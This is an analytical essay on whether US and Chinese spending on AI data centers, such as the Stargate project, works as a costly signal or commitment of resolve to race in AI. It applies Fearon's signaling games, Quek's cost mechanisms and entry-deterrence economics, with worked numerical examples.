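# AI data center investment as a costly signal of resolve to race

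## The claim that building data centers shows a state will not slow down

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. Since early 2025, companies in the United States and China have put hundreds of billions of dollars into these centers and their power plants, with their governments' encouragement. Some officials and commentators treat this spending as a costly signal of resolve. In their view, it is evidence that a country will keep developing AI at full speed whatever its rivals do, and rivals should believe it because it is so expensive.

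The best-known example is Stargate, a new company that would build data centers across the United States. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. According to the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he called the project "a resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential" and said it would invest at least $500 billion. He named China as a competitor, claimed that such money would normally have gone there, and promised emergency declarations to speed up the power supply.

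The companies worded their plans more carefully. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank, said that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". At the podium, Son described the $500 billion as a goal. In the statement, the companies also promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and to give the country a capability for protecting its national security.

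None of the four men said that the spending proved the United States would refuse to slow down. People reach that conclusion by combining the spending with other official statements. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a quotation from Trump calling for unchallenged technological dominance. A few weeks later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in one sentence that the United States "stands resolved" both to accelerate AI and to build the infrastructure for it (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). In September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the news report *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can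 Wait* (2026).

In this debate, a race is a contest in which each side tries to reach more capable AI first and sets its pace by the other's. Slowing down means limiting the pace of frontier development, the work on the most capable models, either alone or by agreement. OpenAI and SoftBank's joint statement gave two uses for the new chips, training leading models and delivering products. A government could cap the training and leave every data center running to deliver products. The same people can also favor both building data centers and slowing down. The day before Trump's remark in September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up. Altman, whose company operates Stargate, publicly agreed.

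### Resolve, signals and commitments

Resolve is how much a state is willing to give up or risk to get its way. Here, that means continuing to develop AI at full speed when a rival does not yield. Nobody outside a government can observe its resolve directly, and some people inside it may not be able to either. Game theorists call this kind of private information, which other players try to infer, a player's type. In the simplest case there are two types, high resolve and low resolve.

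Words do not distinguish a resolved state from a less resolved one. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, sets out the standard reasoning in *International Security* that actors with good or bad intentions could equally well take a costless action, so observers learn nothing credible from it. A costly signal reveals a state's resolve because a less resolved state would not find the action worth its cost. The cost therefore has to be high for the less resolved state, which is different from being high in dollars.

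A commitment, unlike a signal, changes the actor's own later incentives or options so that it will do what it says. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe this as the difference between conveying information and shaping the choices a state will later face.

A woman applies for a job six hours from her home and drives to the interview at her own expense. A lukewarm applicant would not give up a day and a tank of fuel, so the employer learns that she is keen, unless she was coming to town for a wedding anyway. But the drive does not bind her. If a better offer arrives next week, she is as free to say no as before, because the fuel is gone either way. Giving up her flat and renting one across the street from the office would change what she does later, because refusing the job would then be expensive. She would probably take it even if her enthusiasm faded.

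The political scientist James Fearon made this distinction for international crises in 1997, calling the two kinds of signal "sinking costs" and "tying hands". Martin (2010) points out in *International Institutions* that in practice one action may do both. Her example, taken from Branislav Slantchev, is military mobilization, which costs money and also improves the state's chances if war comes. Data centers are similar, though neither Martin nor Slantchev was writing about them. A company can't get back the money it spends on construction, and the finished capacity makes further AI development cheaper.

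How strongly data center investment signals resolve depends on its net signaling cost, which is what the investment costs the sender minus the return the sender expects apart from any value as a signal. Trump's own account suggests that this cost is small. In January 2025 he said that the money would otherwise have gone abroad, mainly to China. In October 2026 he was still warning that data centers could move to China if Americans turned them away, the news agency IANS (2026) reported in *Trump: Data centres will go to China if US says no*. If investors would have built somewhere anyway because they expected to profit, the United States gained by getting a site in Texas, and a rival has little reason to see that site as a sacrifice.

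### Four links between the money and the rival

For a buildout (the construction of data centers with their chips and power supply) to influence a rival by showing resolve, four things must happen in order: someone spends the money, the rival sees the spending, the rival infers something about resolve, and the rival acts on that inference. The claim can fail at any step, in quite different ways.

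The first link fails if the money never arrives or was coming already. Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, then a close ally of Trump and a rival of Altman, wrote the day after the Stargate announcement, "They don't actually have the money." Musk said SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, and Altman told him he was wrong. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ questioned whether Stargate was new, since the website The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion project of the same name. Some construction had begun, however. Ellison said at the White House that ten buildings were already going up in Texas. By September 2025, SoftBank (2025) counted nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, though planned capacity may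 not all be built.

The second link can fail even though a building of half a million square feet is hard to hide. A rival may take an inflated announcement at face value, miss a site, or see the site without knowing whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centers might require fairly invasive tracking of computing power. It is also hard to learn what the rival saw. *Trump says Jensen Huang deserves 'second chance'* (Combs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump said China's president, Xi Jinping, had congratulated him on American success in AI. That is the sender's report of the receiver's view, and a leader can congratulate another on past success without believing anything about whether the other would slow down later.

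The third link, from spending to resolve, is the most difficult because it is unclear whose resolve the money would show. GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* reports that Stargate is a privately funded joint venture, and one of its first funders, MGX, belongs to Abu Dhabi. Trump took credit for organizing it, but Defense One observed that he did not explain what part the government would play. SoftBank's willingness to risk its capital is good evidence of what Son thinks AI will earn, but much weaker evidence of what Washington would bear to stay ahead.

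Some early commentators described the investment as a signal to the market or from companies, rather than from one state to another. Richard Whittle, an economist quoted in EQT's *Stargate vs DeepSeek*, called Stargate "a big signal to the market". Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, spoke of a global AI race but interpreted the investment as companies showing their confidence in the United States as a hub for innovation.

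Two considerations support the claim. First, the returns are uncertain. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*, stressed that nobody knew how to make money from AI on such a scale. The less sure the profit, the more the spending looks like a real cost, though investors still bear it. Second, a rival may not distinguish firms from the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts discussed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that achieved superhuman play at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing sees Stargate the same way, it may infer national resolve from private spending, whether or not the inference is sound.

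Government actions would be better evidence if they required the government to give something up. The emergency declarations that Trump promised might qualify. His November 2026 threat to put a "tremendous tax" on companies that build data centers in other countries hardly qualifies yet, because according to *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026), he had not discussed it with his staff and gave no details.

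Even a government that wants to signal has no agreed code for doing so with data centers. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes how the American DEFCON scale of military readiness ties each threat level to preset actions that are both costly and informative. A foreign general who sees the level change knows roughly what it means, but a new data center in Texas could mean preparation for a race or demand for chatbots. The technology adds to the ambiguity. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models are so cheap to convert from civilian to military use that other states struggle to discern the intentions behind them.

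At the fourth link, the rival believes the signal but still does not do what the sender hoped. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports a similar result from controlled experiments. Participants randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but the recipients did not give way as the senders expected. A rival facing a data center buildout also has a strong reason not to give way, since doing so would mean accepting second place in a technology that both governments describe as decisive. Analysts in January 2025 expected China to keep investing aggressively, Gao reported in *US's US$500 billion Stargate program sparks intensified AI race with China*.

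### Resolve, bluff, or a reason to build faster

A rival can see a large buildout as a sign of resolve and conclude that the builder will not slow down. It can also see a bluff by a state with low resolve that wants to look determined. Martin's model of states joining international institutions shows when that suspicion is reasonable: if joining demands little of a state, unreliable states join along with reliable ones, and membership no longer distinguishes them. Or the rival can treat the buildout as a reason to accelerate, because the new capacity could leave it behind.

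Convincing a rival that a state will not slow down can lead the rival to speed up. A government that becomes convinced the other side will never slow down loses its main reason for holding back in the hope of a deal. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) makes the general point that threatened states often arm, seek new allies or strike first once they believe another state is hostile, whereas in simpler models they can only back down or stand firm. So if China speeds up after an American announcement, it may still have found the announcement completely convincing. A rival that suspects a bluff may also speed up, since the chips will work whatever their owner intends.

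The size of the lead also matters. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that publishes a warning about a dangerous capability while a competitor watches. The competitor weighs the gains from moving early against the costs of rushing, including the risk of an accident, and accelerates if it thinks it likely enough that the first laboratory has made real progress. This holds as long as the lead is contestable. If the lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage the competitor. To show how fast laboratories respond to such news, Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. The model is about laboratories and warnings, but if the same reasoning applies to states and data centers, a buildout would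 be most likely to speed up a rival when it is large enough to worry the rival but small enough to match.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had similar doubts about Stargate from the start. In a post that Goldman quoted, he wrote that the project could help the United States stay ahead, but that barring something like a war, China would have its own superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at most a year after the United States did. A rival that expects to be only a year behind has little reason to stop.

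### Costly signals in earlier work on AI

Researchers have applied costly signaling to AI before, mainly for the opposite purpose. The fullest treatment is *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It uses the four mechanisms in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which added two to Fearon's original pair.

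| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it backs down | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, pledges to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Licensing rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever happens next | Sustained verification, accounting tools for chips in data centers |
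| Reducible costs | At the start, with part recovered by following through | More interpretable models, work on standards |

Reducible costs are the least intuitive of these. Quek gives the example of a state that builds bomb shelters. It pays for them now but recovers some of the cost if it goes to war, because fewer of its people die.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. This definition suits tying hands but fits sunk costs poorly, since a sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender backs down. The difference matters for data centers because someone using the looser definition can infer "they would lose a fortune by stopping" from "they have spent a fortune" without showing that stopping would cause any further loss.

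The examples in the CSET brief are nearly all ways for a government or company to show that it is careful, and the brief's stated aim is to prevent misperception and accidental escalation. Its three case studies cover military AI, "democratic AI" that respects human rights, and how companies release language models. None covers buying computing power to show determination. The brief does warn that private firms lead much of the innovation and may have different interests from their home state, which applies directly to such purchases. Owen Daniels of CSET also wrote about avoiding miscalculation in *Costly signaling* (2023), an opinion piece on President Biden's executive order on AI.

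Patell and Guest also study reassurance, asking how the United States could convince others that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. This requires them to reverse Fearon's definitions, so that tying hands penalizes a state for attacking rather than for backing down from a fight. They conclude that sunk costs reassure poorly, because an aggressive state would also gladly incur them and wait for a chance to attack. That result does not automatically carry over to signals of resolve, where a resolved state may have more to gain than an irresolute one from persuading its rival.

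One of their objections does apply to data centers. The standard models assume that a state's type stays fixed, but a government's personnel can change, and so can their views. Son told Trump that the $500 billion would come "within your term". The data centers will still be there under the next president, but a rival cannot infer that president's resolve from a decision made in 2025.

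## When spending reveals resolve

The standard account of how spending can reveal resolve comes from the study of war. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, analyzed two games between a defender, who holds something of value, and a challenger, who wants it. In the sunk-cost game, as Quek lays it out in a supplement to his paper on signaling mechanisms, the players move in this order:

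1. Each side learns privately how much it values the prize, which is its type.
2. The defender spends some amount on a signal, or nothing, and the challenger sees how much.
3. The challenger decides whether to challenge. If it doesn't, the game ends and the defender keeps the prize.
4. If the challenge comes, the defender fights or backs down. In a fight it wins with a known probability, and both sides bear the costs of war.

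The defender can't recover the money whatever happens, so the spending can deter a challenge only by changing what the challenger believes. The tying-hands game has the same moves, but the defender suffers a penalty only if it backs down after a challenge.

Fearon had troop movements and public threats in mind, so his games must be adapted to apply to AI. The prize is now the lead in AI, and a rival challenges by continuing to develop at full speed, or contesting the lead. War stands for a race in which both sides go at full speed, which may bring expense and accidents, and backing down stands for slowing down.

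### A worked example

Suppose state A values leading at 100 if its resolve is high and at 30 if its resolve is low. Rival B doesn't know which value is the true one. If B contests the lead and A races, A wins half the time, and the race costs A 20. If A slows down instead, it gets 0. With high resolve, A expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from racing, so it races. With low resolve, it expects 0.5 × 30 − 20 = −5, so it slows down.

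B values leading at 30 and faces the same odds and cost. If B contests against a high-resolve A, they race, which is worth −5 to B, so B would rather yield and get 0. If B contests against a low-resolve A, B takes the lead without a race and gets 30. When B thinks the probability of high resolve is μ, contesting is worth 30(1 − μ) − 5μ. That is positive when μ is below 6/7, so B has to be about 86 percent sure that A has high resolve before it yields.

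Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to have high or low resolve. B contests, and a high-resolve A races, so A gets 30 instead of 100 and B gets −5 instead of 0. Both would do better if A could prove its resolve, but A can't do that with words alone.

Now let A make a visible investment that it can't recover, and suppose B yields whenever it sees one. A low-resolve A that copies the investment gets 30 minus the cost, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so it copies if the cost is below 30. A high-resolve A gets 100 minus the cost, compared with 30 from racing, so it invests if the cost is below 70. The investment separates the two types only if it costs between 30 and 70.

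The lower limit is what an irresolute A would gain by fooling B, so it rises with the value of the prize. If even an irresolute government valued the lead in AI at trillions of dollars, it would be willing to spend hundreds of billions on a bluff to win it, and a rival who understood this would not take that spending as a sign of resolve.

A resolved A will spend at most what it saves when B spares it a race. In *Dynamic Screening*, Reich (2025) bases an objection to costly signaling on this limit: the better a state expects to do by fighting, the less it will give up to avoid a fight. In his model of a crisis, each side can escalate, concede or wait at any moment, and loses a little for as long as it waits. The most resolved states escalate early and the least resolved concede early. Moderately resolved states accept the losses from waiting so that they can keep negotiating, and their rivals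 come to see this as hesitation.

The same thing can happen in the example. If a high-resolve A expected to win the race nine times in ten, racing would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70, and A would pay at most 30 to avoid it. A low-resolve A would pay up to 30 to fake resolve, so no amount of spending would distinguish the two. A government that confident would simply race, but racing also involves building data centers. B would see construction in either case and could not tell from that alone whether A was trying to persuade it or to win.

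### Bluffing, and the case for tying hands

Fearon found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal, meaning that no one spends the money or stakes a reputation and then backs down when challenged. In the sunk-cost game, this result depends on the sender being free to choose how much to spend. A resolved A can always spend slightly more than 30, and B can work out that an irresolute A wouldn't do that even if B were certain to believe it. Fearon considered the result a puzzle because the reasoning seems plausible, yet real leaders sometimes bluff.

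His other result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Suppose A can arrange to suffer a penalty of 10 if it slows down after B contests. A low-resolve A would then race, because racing gives it −5 and slowing down gives it −10. B knows that A will race whatever its type, so B yields and A never incurs the penalty.

| | No signal | Sinking 30 | Tying hands |
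|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff with high resolve | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| A's payoff with low resolve | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Average at even odds | 15 | 35 | 65 |

B learns nothing about A's resolve from the penalty. It yields because even an irresolute A now has a reason to race.

The danger appears once some rivals won't yield to anyone. A rival that valued leading at 60 would expect 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10 from a race, so it would race even against a high-resolve A. If one rival in ten is like this and A signals by sinking costs, a full race happens only when such a rival meets a high-resolve A, or 5 percent of the time. If A ties its hands instead, a low-resolve A must also race such a rival, which doubles the figure to 10 percent. Both are far below the 50 percent that results without a signal.

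Penalties also have to be large enough to deter bluffing. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* shows that when they are too small, an irresolute defender bluffs because it can bear the penalty for backing down. In the example, if A's penalty for breaking its pledge is only 4, B still contests about 88% of the time. Sawada and his co-authors review the evidence on audience costs (the penalties leaders face at home or abroad for breaking a public threat) and conclude that they seem to exist, but that there is much less support for their usually being large enough to bind anyone.

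### Subtracting what the investment earns

A data center earns money, unlike the pure sunk cost in Fearon's game. Suppose A spends 40 on one and expects to get 15 back by renting out computing power, whether or not it later slows down. The outlay of 40 falls between 30 and 70, but the net signaling cost is 25. A low-resolve A therefore copies the investment, because it gains 30 − 25 = 5 if it persuades B.

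The low-resolve A can't copy every time, or B would stop treating investment as a sign of high resolve. If A is equally likely to have high or low resolve and only one size of investment is available, then in equilibrium the low-resolve A copies one time in six and B contests one investment in six. Seeing an investment still raises B's confidence that A has high resolve, but only from 50 to 86 percent, the point at which B is indifferent between yielding and contesting.

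In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) gets the same pattern from a model of a military crisis in which victory is worth 10. If escalating costs a weak challenger 11, it never bluffs, since even a certain victory would leave it worse off. If escalating costs 7, it bluffs exactly as often as it would if escalating were free, but the defender resists only 3 times in 20 instead of half the time.

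Once A expects the investment to make a profit, even this partial information disappears. A low-resolve A would always build the data center, because it gains even if B contests and it immediately slows down. After seeing the data center built, B therefore still puts the probability of high resolve at 50 percent. The table shows how much more A must spend to separate the types as the share it expects to earn back grows.

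| Share of the outlay A expects to earn back | Outlay that separates the types |
|---|---|
| None | 30 to 70 |
| 37.5 percent (15 out of 40) | 48 to 112 |
| 90 percent | 300 to 700 |
| 100 percent or more | No amount |

A very large buildout can therefore be a signal even if A recovers most of the money. But B would have to know A's expected return precisely. An outlay of 400 has a net cost of 40 if A expects to recover 90 percent, which is enough to separate the types. If A expects to recover 95 percent, the net cost is only 20, and the low type would copy the signal. B is unlikely to know a competitor's forecast to within five percentage points, and the companies making the forecasts may not have much confidence in them.

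B also needs to know what A expected to earn when it invested, which may differ from what A eventually earned. If investors lose everything on a data center they thought would be profitable, their loss is no more evidence of resolve than a profit would have been. Investing despite uncertain returns isn't enough to show resolve either. A 50% chance of earning 100 on an outlay of 40 is worth 50 on average, so an irresolute investor who can tolerate the risk would take it. Uncertainty adds to the signaling cost only to the extent that the investor dislikes risk or the gamble loses money on average.

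Governments seem to run into the same difficulty with weapons. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) collected the examples of sinking costs in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. (This is Dan Altman, not Sam Altman of OpenAI.) They argue that a state with money to spend on a signal would usually rather use it to improve its chances of winning a war or to pay some of the war's costs in advance. A purely sunk investment in AI would be something like building a data center and never switching it on, which nobody has an incentive to do.

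It helps the sender if the investment is useful in itself. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation at Purdue University, makes this case for military mobilization. In its model, an investment that also makes a state stronger can be better than tying hands, because the state has something to fall back on if deterrence fails. But the same usefulness makes the signal harder for the receiver to interpret, because an irresolute A might have found the investment useful too. Income from ordinary customers, for example, is useful to A whether or not it is resolved.

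### Investment driven by optimism

People who expect AI to earn a great deal will build more data centers than people who don't, even if both care equally about beating a rival. Suppose the outlay is again 40, and half of all possible A's are optimists who expect to earn back 60, while half are pessimists who expect 5. Assume also that optimism is unrelated to resolve.

All the optimists build, since they expect a profit of 20. A pessimist with low resolve faces a net cost of 35 and doesn't build. A pessimist with high resolve would pay 35 if B then yielded. But if it built, only two thirds of the builders would have high resolve, less than the six sevenths B requires to yield. B would contest anyway, so the pessimist with high resolve doesn't build either. Since only optimists build, B learns A's opinion of the market but nothing about its resolve.

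In practice, optimism and resolve probably go together to some degree. A government that expects AI to transform its economy is likely to value leading more. Heavy investment would then be some evidence that the builder sees a large prize, and a rival would be right to take it into account.

But expected value is a poor substitute for resolve. It depends on forecasts, so a few years of disappointing revenue could end the building without any concession by the rival. It also doesn't show how much the builder would risk. A company could expect excellent returns from selling AI services and still favor slowing down at the frontier, because it fears an accident or because slightly older models would satisfy most of its customers. The investment would reveal A's willingness to race only if B saw A keep building after A had stopped expecting a profit.

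### Sorting the parts of a buildout

A data center's costs come at different times and under different conditions, though the example treats them as a single payment. Quek distinguishes four mechanisms (sunk, installment, reducible and tied-hands costs) that help separate these costs.

His own example is a nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost that can easily rival the sunk cost. He cites $384 million as the total cost of building the special storage inside existing European air bases, and estimates that maintaining a single nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. He also points out that a government that has only announced a base has promised future payments but hasn't sunk any cost yet.

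Quek did not write about data centers, but his categories fit them reasonably well.

| Part of a buildout | Mechanism | What weakens it as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Site work that the owner abandons | Sunk cost | The owner can sell or reuse the land and grid connection |
| Power bills and staff | Installment cost | The owner can switch the chips off |
| Chips that pay back only if frontier work goes on | Reducible cost | The same chips can serve ordinary customers |
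| Public pledges to stay ahead | Tied hands | Nobody punishes the leader who breaks them |

By this classification, the $500 billion announced for Stargate in January 2025 was mostly a promise of installments. Only the money already spent on construction in Texas was a sunk cost. Each later payment turns some of the promise into a sunk cost, so a rival who waits a few years has more evidence for judging resolve than one who reacts to the announcement.

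Quek distinguishes two kinds of installment, and power bills could be either. In the stricter kind, the sender can't stop paying, perhaps because dismantling the thing costs more than maintaining it. A contract that obliged a company to pay for electricity whether or not it used any would be close to this. In the looser kind, the sender can stop paying, so a rival will discount the signal. An ordinary electricity bill is of this kind, because the company saves money as soon as it slows down. A sender who wants such installments to count may need to support them with a second signal, a separate penalty for stopping.

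Reducible costs are the most promising part of a buildout as a signal of resolve, because they fall more heavily on an actor that would slow down than on one that would keep racing. Quek describes three ways a state can recover such a cost. The spending may prepay for something the state would need in a war anyway, such as weapons. It may make the war less painful, as bomb shelters do. Or the state may recover a political loss, as when a government loses support by raising taxes for defense and regains it after a war shows the spending was justified.

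During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an American order to prepare hospitals for casualties. According to the history that Quek cites, Nikita Khrushchev received this report, among others, just before he decided to propose a settlement. Neither measure cost much compared with a fleet, but both were convincing because a government that didn't expect to fight had little use for them.

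Chips are less like those hospitals than they first appear. Suppose a company buys chips to train frontier models and its government then slows frontier development. If the company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions at nearly the same profit, it recovers the cost either way, and the purchase reveals little about resolve. The reducible cost is the difference between what the chips would earn in frontier work and in their next best use. That difference would be large for equipment useful only for an enormous training run and small for equipment that suits any customer.

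A large difference creates a further complication. If A recovers 15 of its 40 only by continuing to race, then after B contests, a low-resolve A gets −40 from slowing down and −5 − 40 + 15 = −30 from racing, so it races. The investment has changed what A will do, so B can't treat it merely as information about the kind of state A already was. Pure sunk costs never have this effect, and the results Fearon proved for them don't automatically carry over. Slantchev (2005), for example, finds in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that bluffing is possible in equilibrium when spending also raises the chance of winning.

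Public pledges carry no penalty unless the leader breaks them and somebody objects. A president who promises that the country will stay ahead in AI could later sign an agreement to slow down and describe it as the way to stay ahead. The companies' wording is even less binding, since a firm that "intends to invest" can change its mind without breaking its word.

### Rules fixed in advance

In Fearon's games, the sender knows its own resolve when it chooses a signal. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Hiroto Sawada and three co-authors, September 2026) reverses this order. A government first adopts a public rule that assigns one action to high resolve and a different action to low resolve. It then learns its resolve and takes the action the rule prescribes. It can still choose whether to fight or back down, but it can no longer choose its signal.

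A binding rule removes the need for expensive signals. Normally the resolved A must spend 30 because anything less would tempt the irresolute A to copy it. Under a binding rule the irresolute A can't copy, so the two actions only have to look different. The rule could require A to spend 1 if its resolve is high and nothing if it is low, and B would learn as much as from an investment of 30.

The government can save still more by choosing which type pays. Suppose the probability of high resolve is 80 percent. Without a rule, A spends an average of 0.8 × 30 = 24. A rule that has the resolved type spend 1 lowers the average to 0.8, and a rule that has the irresolute type spend 1 instead lowers it to 0.2. Under the second rule, A shows high resolve by spending nothing and low resolve by spending. Sawada and his co-authors prove that this reversal is better whenever high resolve is more likely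 than low.

The proof requires a condition on the distribution of rivals the sender may face. Common distributions satisfy it when those rivals value the prize highly enough compared with the cost of war. The worked example doesn't satisfy it, because A knows exactly how much B wants the lead, and A could do even better in that example with a rule that sometimes hides its low resolve. Commitment still produces a saving in both cases.

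Such a rule does not make war more likely than ordinary sunk-cost signaling does. It also works better than tying hands when the available penalties are too small to stop bluffing, but tying hands with large penalties works better still. A state benefits from being able to bind itself, but wealth is no particular advantage because the signal can be very cheap.

Sawada and his co-authors suggest two ways to do so, laws and automated systems. They cite two building blocks for a binding rule: an American regulation on "graduated mobilization response", which treats planned steps toward mobilization as part of deterrence, and the 1990 National Security Strategy, which called for graduated responses that would themselves signal resolve. They say legislation works best where the rule of law is strong, which probably makes it easier for Washington to use than for Beijing.

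The American AI programs announced in 2025 don't meet the condition. To qualify, a program would need a rule that the government adopted before it knew its resolve, that the rival could see, and that the government could not easily abandon. Stargate is a plan by companies to spend a particular sum, and it doesn't provide for a different sum if American resolve turned out to be lower. In its AI Action Plan, the White House starts from the goal of dominance, so it is announcing a resolve it already claims to have. Trump was free to issue or withhold the emergency declarations he promised.

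Data centers would also be a poor choice of action for such a rule. A cheap signal has to be conspicuous, and one more government-funded data center would not stand out among the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth that companies are building for their own reasons. A formal declaration or a published transfer of funds would be cheaper and easier for a rival to recognize.

A change of government might give legislators a chance to commit in advance, because they don't know how resolved the next president will be. They could pass a law requiring one specific step after each inauguration if the new administration's resolve is high and a different step if it is low. A later legislature might repeal the law, and Sawada and his co-authors leave such imperfect commitment to future research. The harder problem is that someone other than the president would have to judge the president's resolve,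 because a president with low resolve would report that it was high.

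## When built capacity changes what the builder will do

A company that has spent $10 billion on a half-finished data center should ignore that money when it decides whether to finish, because the money is gone either way. It should finish only if the building will earn more than it costs to complete. The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to keep racing, so money already spent cannot by itself commit a rational actor to anything.

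A partly built data center can still commit the company to finishing it. If finishing costs another $2 billion instead of $12 billion, the company will finish in some circumstances where it would not have started. The commitment comes from the low remaining cost, so it would be just as strong if the company had received the half-finished building as a gift.

### Schelling's account of commitment

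The economist Thomas Schelling explained how an actor can gain by limiting its own choices, first in a 1956 article and then in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He was thinking about the American threat to answer an attack on an ally with nuclear war. Carrying out the threat would have been suicidal, so the Soviet Union had reason to doubt it. As Reiter (2025) summarizes it in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Schelling's solution was for a state to make backing out impossible or prohibitively damaging. The small American garrison in West Berlin, for example, could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but if those soldiers had died, a president would have found it very hard to stay out of the war.

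An actor can commit itself either by making it worse to back down or by making it better to go ahead. Slantchev weighs the payoff from peace against the payoff from war. A public pledge lowers the first, and mobilizing troops raises the second. Data centers work like mobilized troops because they make it cheaper to continue, and unlike a pledge, this incentive doesn't need anyone to enforce it.

Reiter doubts that states tie their hands at all. He argues that leaders made flexible commitments throughout the Cold War because they wanted to be able to stay out of the wrong war. If he is right, few governments would build data centers to give up the option of slowing down. But capacity can commit a country without anyone intending it, because companies build data centers to earn revenue and the low cost of continuing is a side effect.

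### How capacity makes a fight credible

Economists studied this kind of commitment in a simpler setting, where an established firm wants to keep a newcomer out of its market. In 1977 Michael Spence argued that the firm could deter entry by holding idle capacity, which it would use to raise output sharply if anyone entered. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, gives Avinash Dixit's objection that this equilibrium was not subgame-perfect, meaning it relied on a threat the firm would not want to carry out once a newcomer had entered.

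Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (*Economic Journal*, 1980) asked what an established firm could do before a newcomer entered the market to change the newcomer's view of what would happen afterward. In his model, as set out in the University of Ferrara's document of the same title, each firm has a fixed cost, a running cost for each unit it produces and a cost for each unit of capacity. To sell one more unit, a firm that has already built capacity pays only the running cost, while a firm without capacity must pay for the capacity as well.

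Suppose the running cost is 20 per unit, capacity costs 30 per unit, and the market price is 140 minus the total number of units sold. A newcomer must also pay 450 to set up. An established firm that faced no threat of entry would build 45 units of capacity and earn 2,025. Against that capacity, a newcomer could earn 506 before setup costs, which is more than 450, so it would enter. If the established firm builds 48 units instead, the newcomer could earn only 441 and stays out. The established firm then earns 2,016, only 9 less than it would with no threat of entry.

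To be deterred, the newcomer has to believe that the established firm would sell all 48 units after entry. The firm would do so if it had already paid for the capacity, but if it still had to buy the capacity, it would sell only 34.5 units and leave room for a competitor.

Idle capacity is a poor threat. With the same numbers, if the established firm built capacity for 60 units, it would want to sell only 50 in competition with a newcomer, so the newcomer could ignore the other ten. Similarly, a rival need not worry about chips that a state would leave switched off in a race.

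Later models qualify this. Deneckere and Faith (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, found that idle capacity can deter entry when firms compete on price and need time to build. Ramey, in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, added fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market. An entrant can then drive the established firm out by building enough capacity, and the established firm usually has to start with less capacity to prevent this. AI developers have avoidable fixed costs too, such as research staff, so a large early buildout may not be the safest way to hold a lead.

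### Whether firms deter rivals this way

Firms seem to use capacity as a deterrent much less than the theory allows. In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, Lieberman (1987) examined 38 chemical product industries and found that established firms rarely built excess capacity to keep others out. They generally invested much as the entrants did.

In a companion study of 39 such industries, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), Lieberman found that where there were only a few large producers, established firms invested faster after a newcomer entered but cut back when another established firm expanded.

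Deterrence may be rare partly because it is worth trying only in some markets. In *Strategic Investment*, a 2022 lecture at MIT, Ellison distinguishes markets that nobody would enter anyway, markets where the established firm can keep others out, and markets where keeping them out is impossible or too expensive. In the next lecture, Ellison reviews tests based on this idea. One covered 63 drugs that lost patent protection between 1986 and 1992. Makers could discourage generic copies by advertising less, since advertising a drug also builds demand for the copies. They advertised least in the second-smallest fifth of markets, where entry was most uncertain, though the pattern was only marginally significant. Another study covered 109 air routes with one dominant carrier. When Southwest became a potential entrant, fares fell most on routes where its entry was neither very likely nor very unlikely.

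These tests concern advertising and fares, but their logic also applies to capacity. A very large prize makes deterrence harder, because entering is worthwhile for the rival despite almost any opposition. If the American and Chinese governments believe what they say about the value of leading in AI, they are in this kind of contest.

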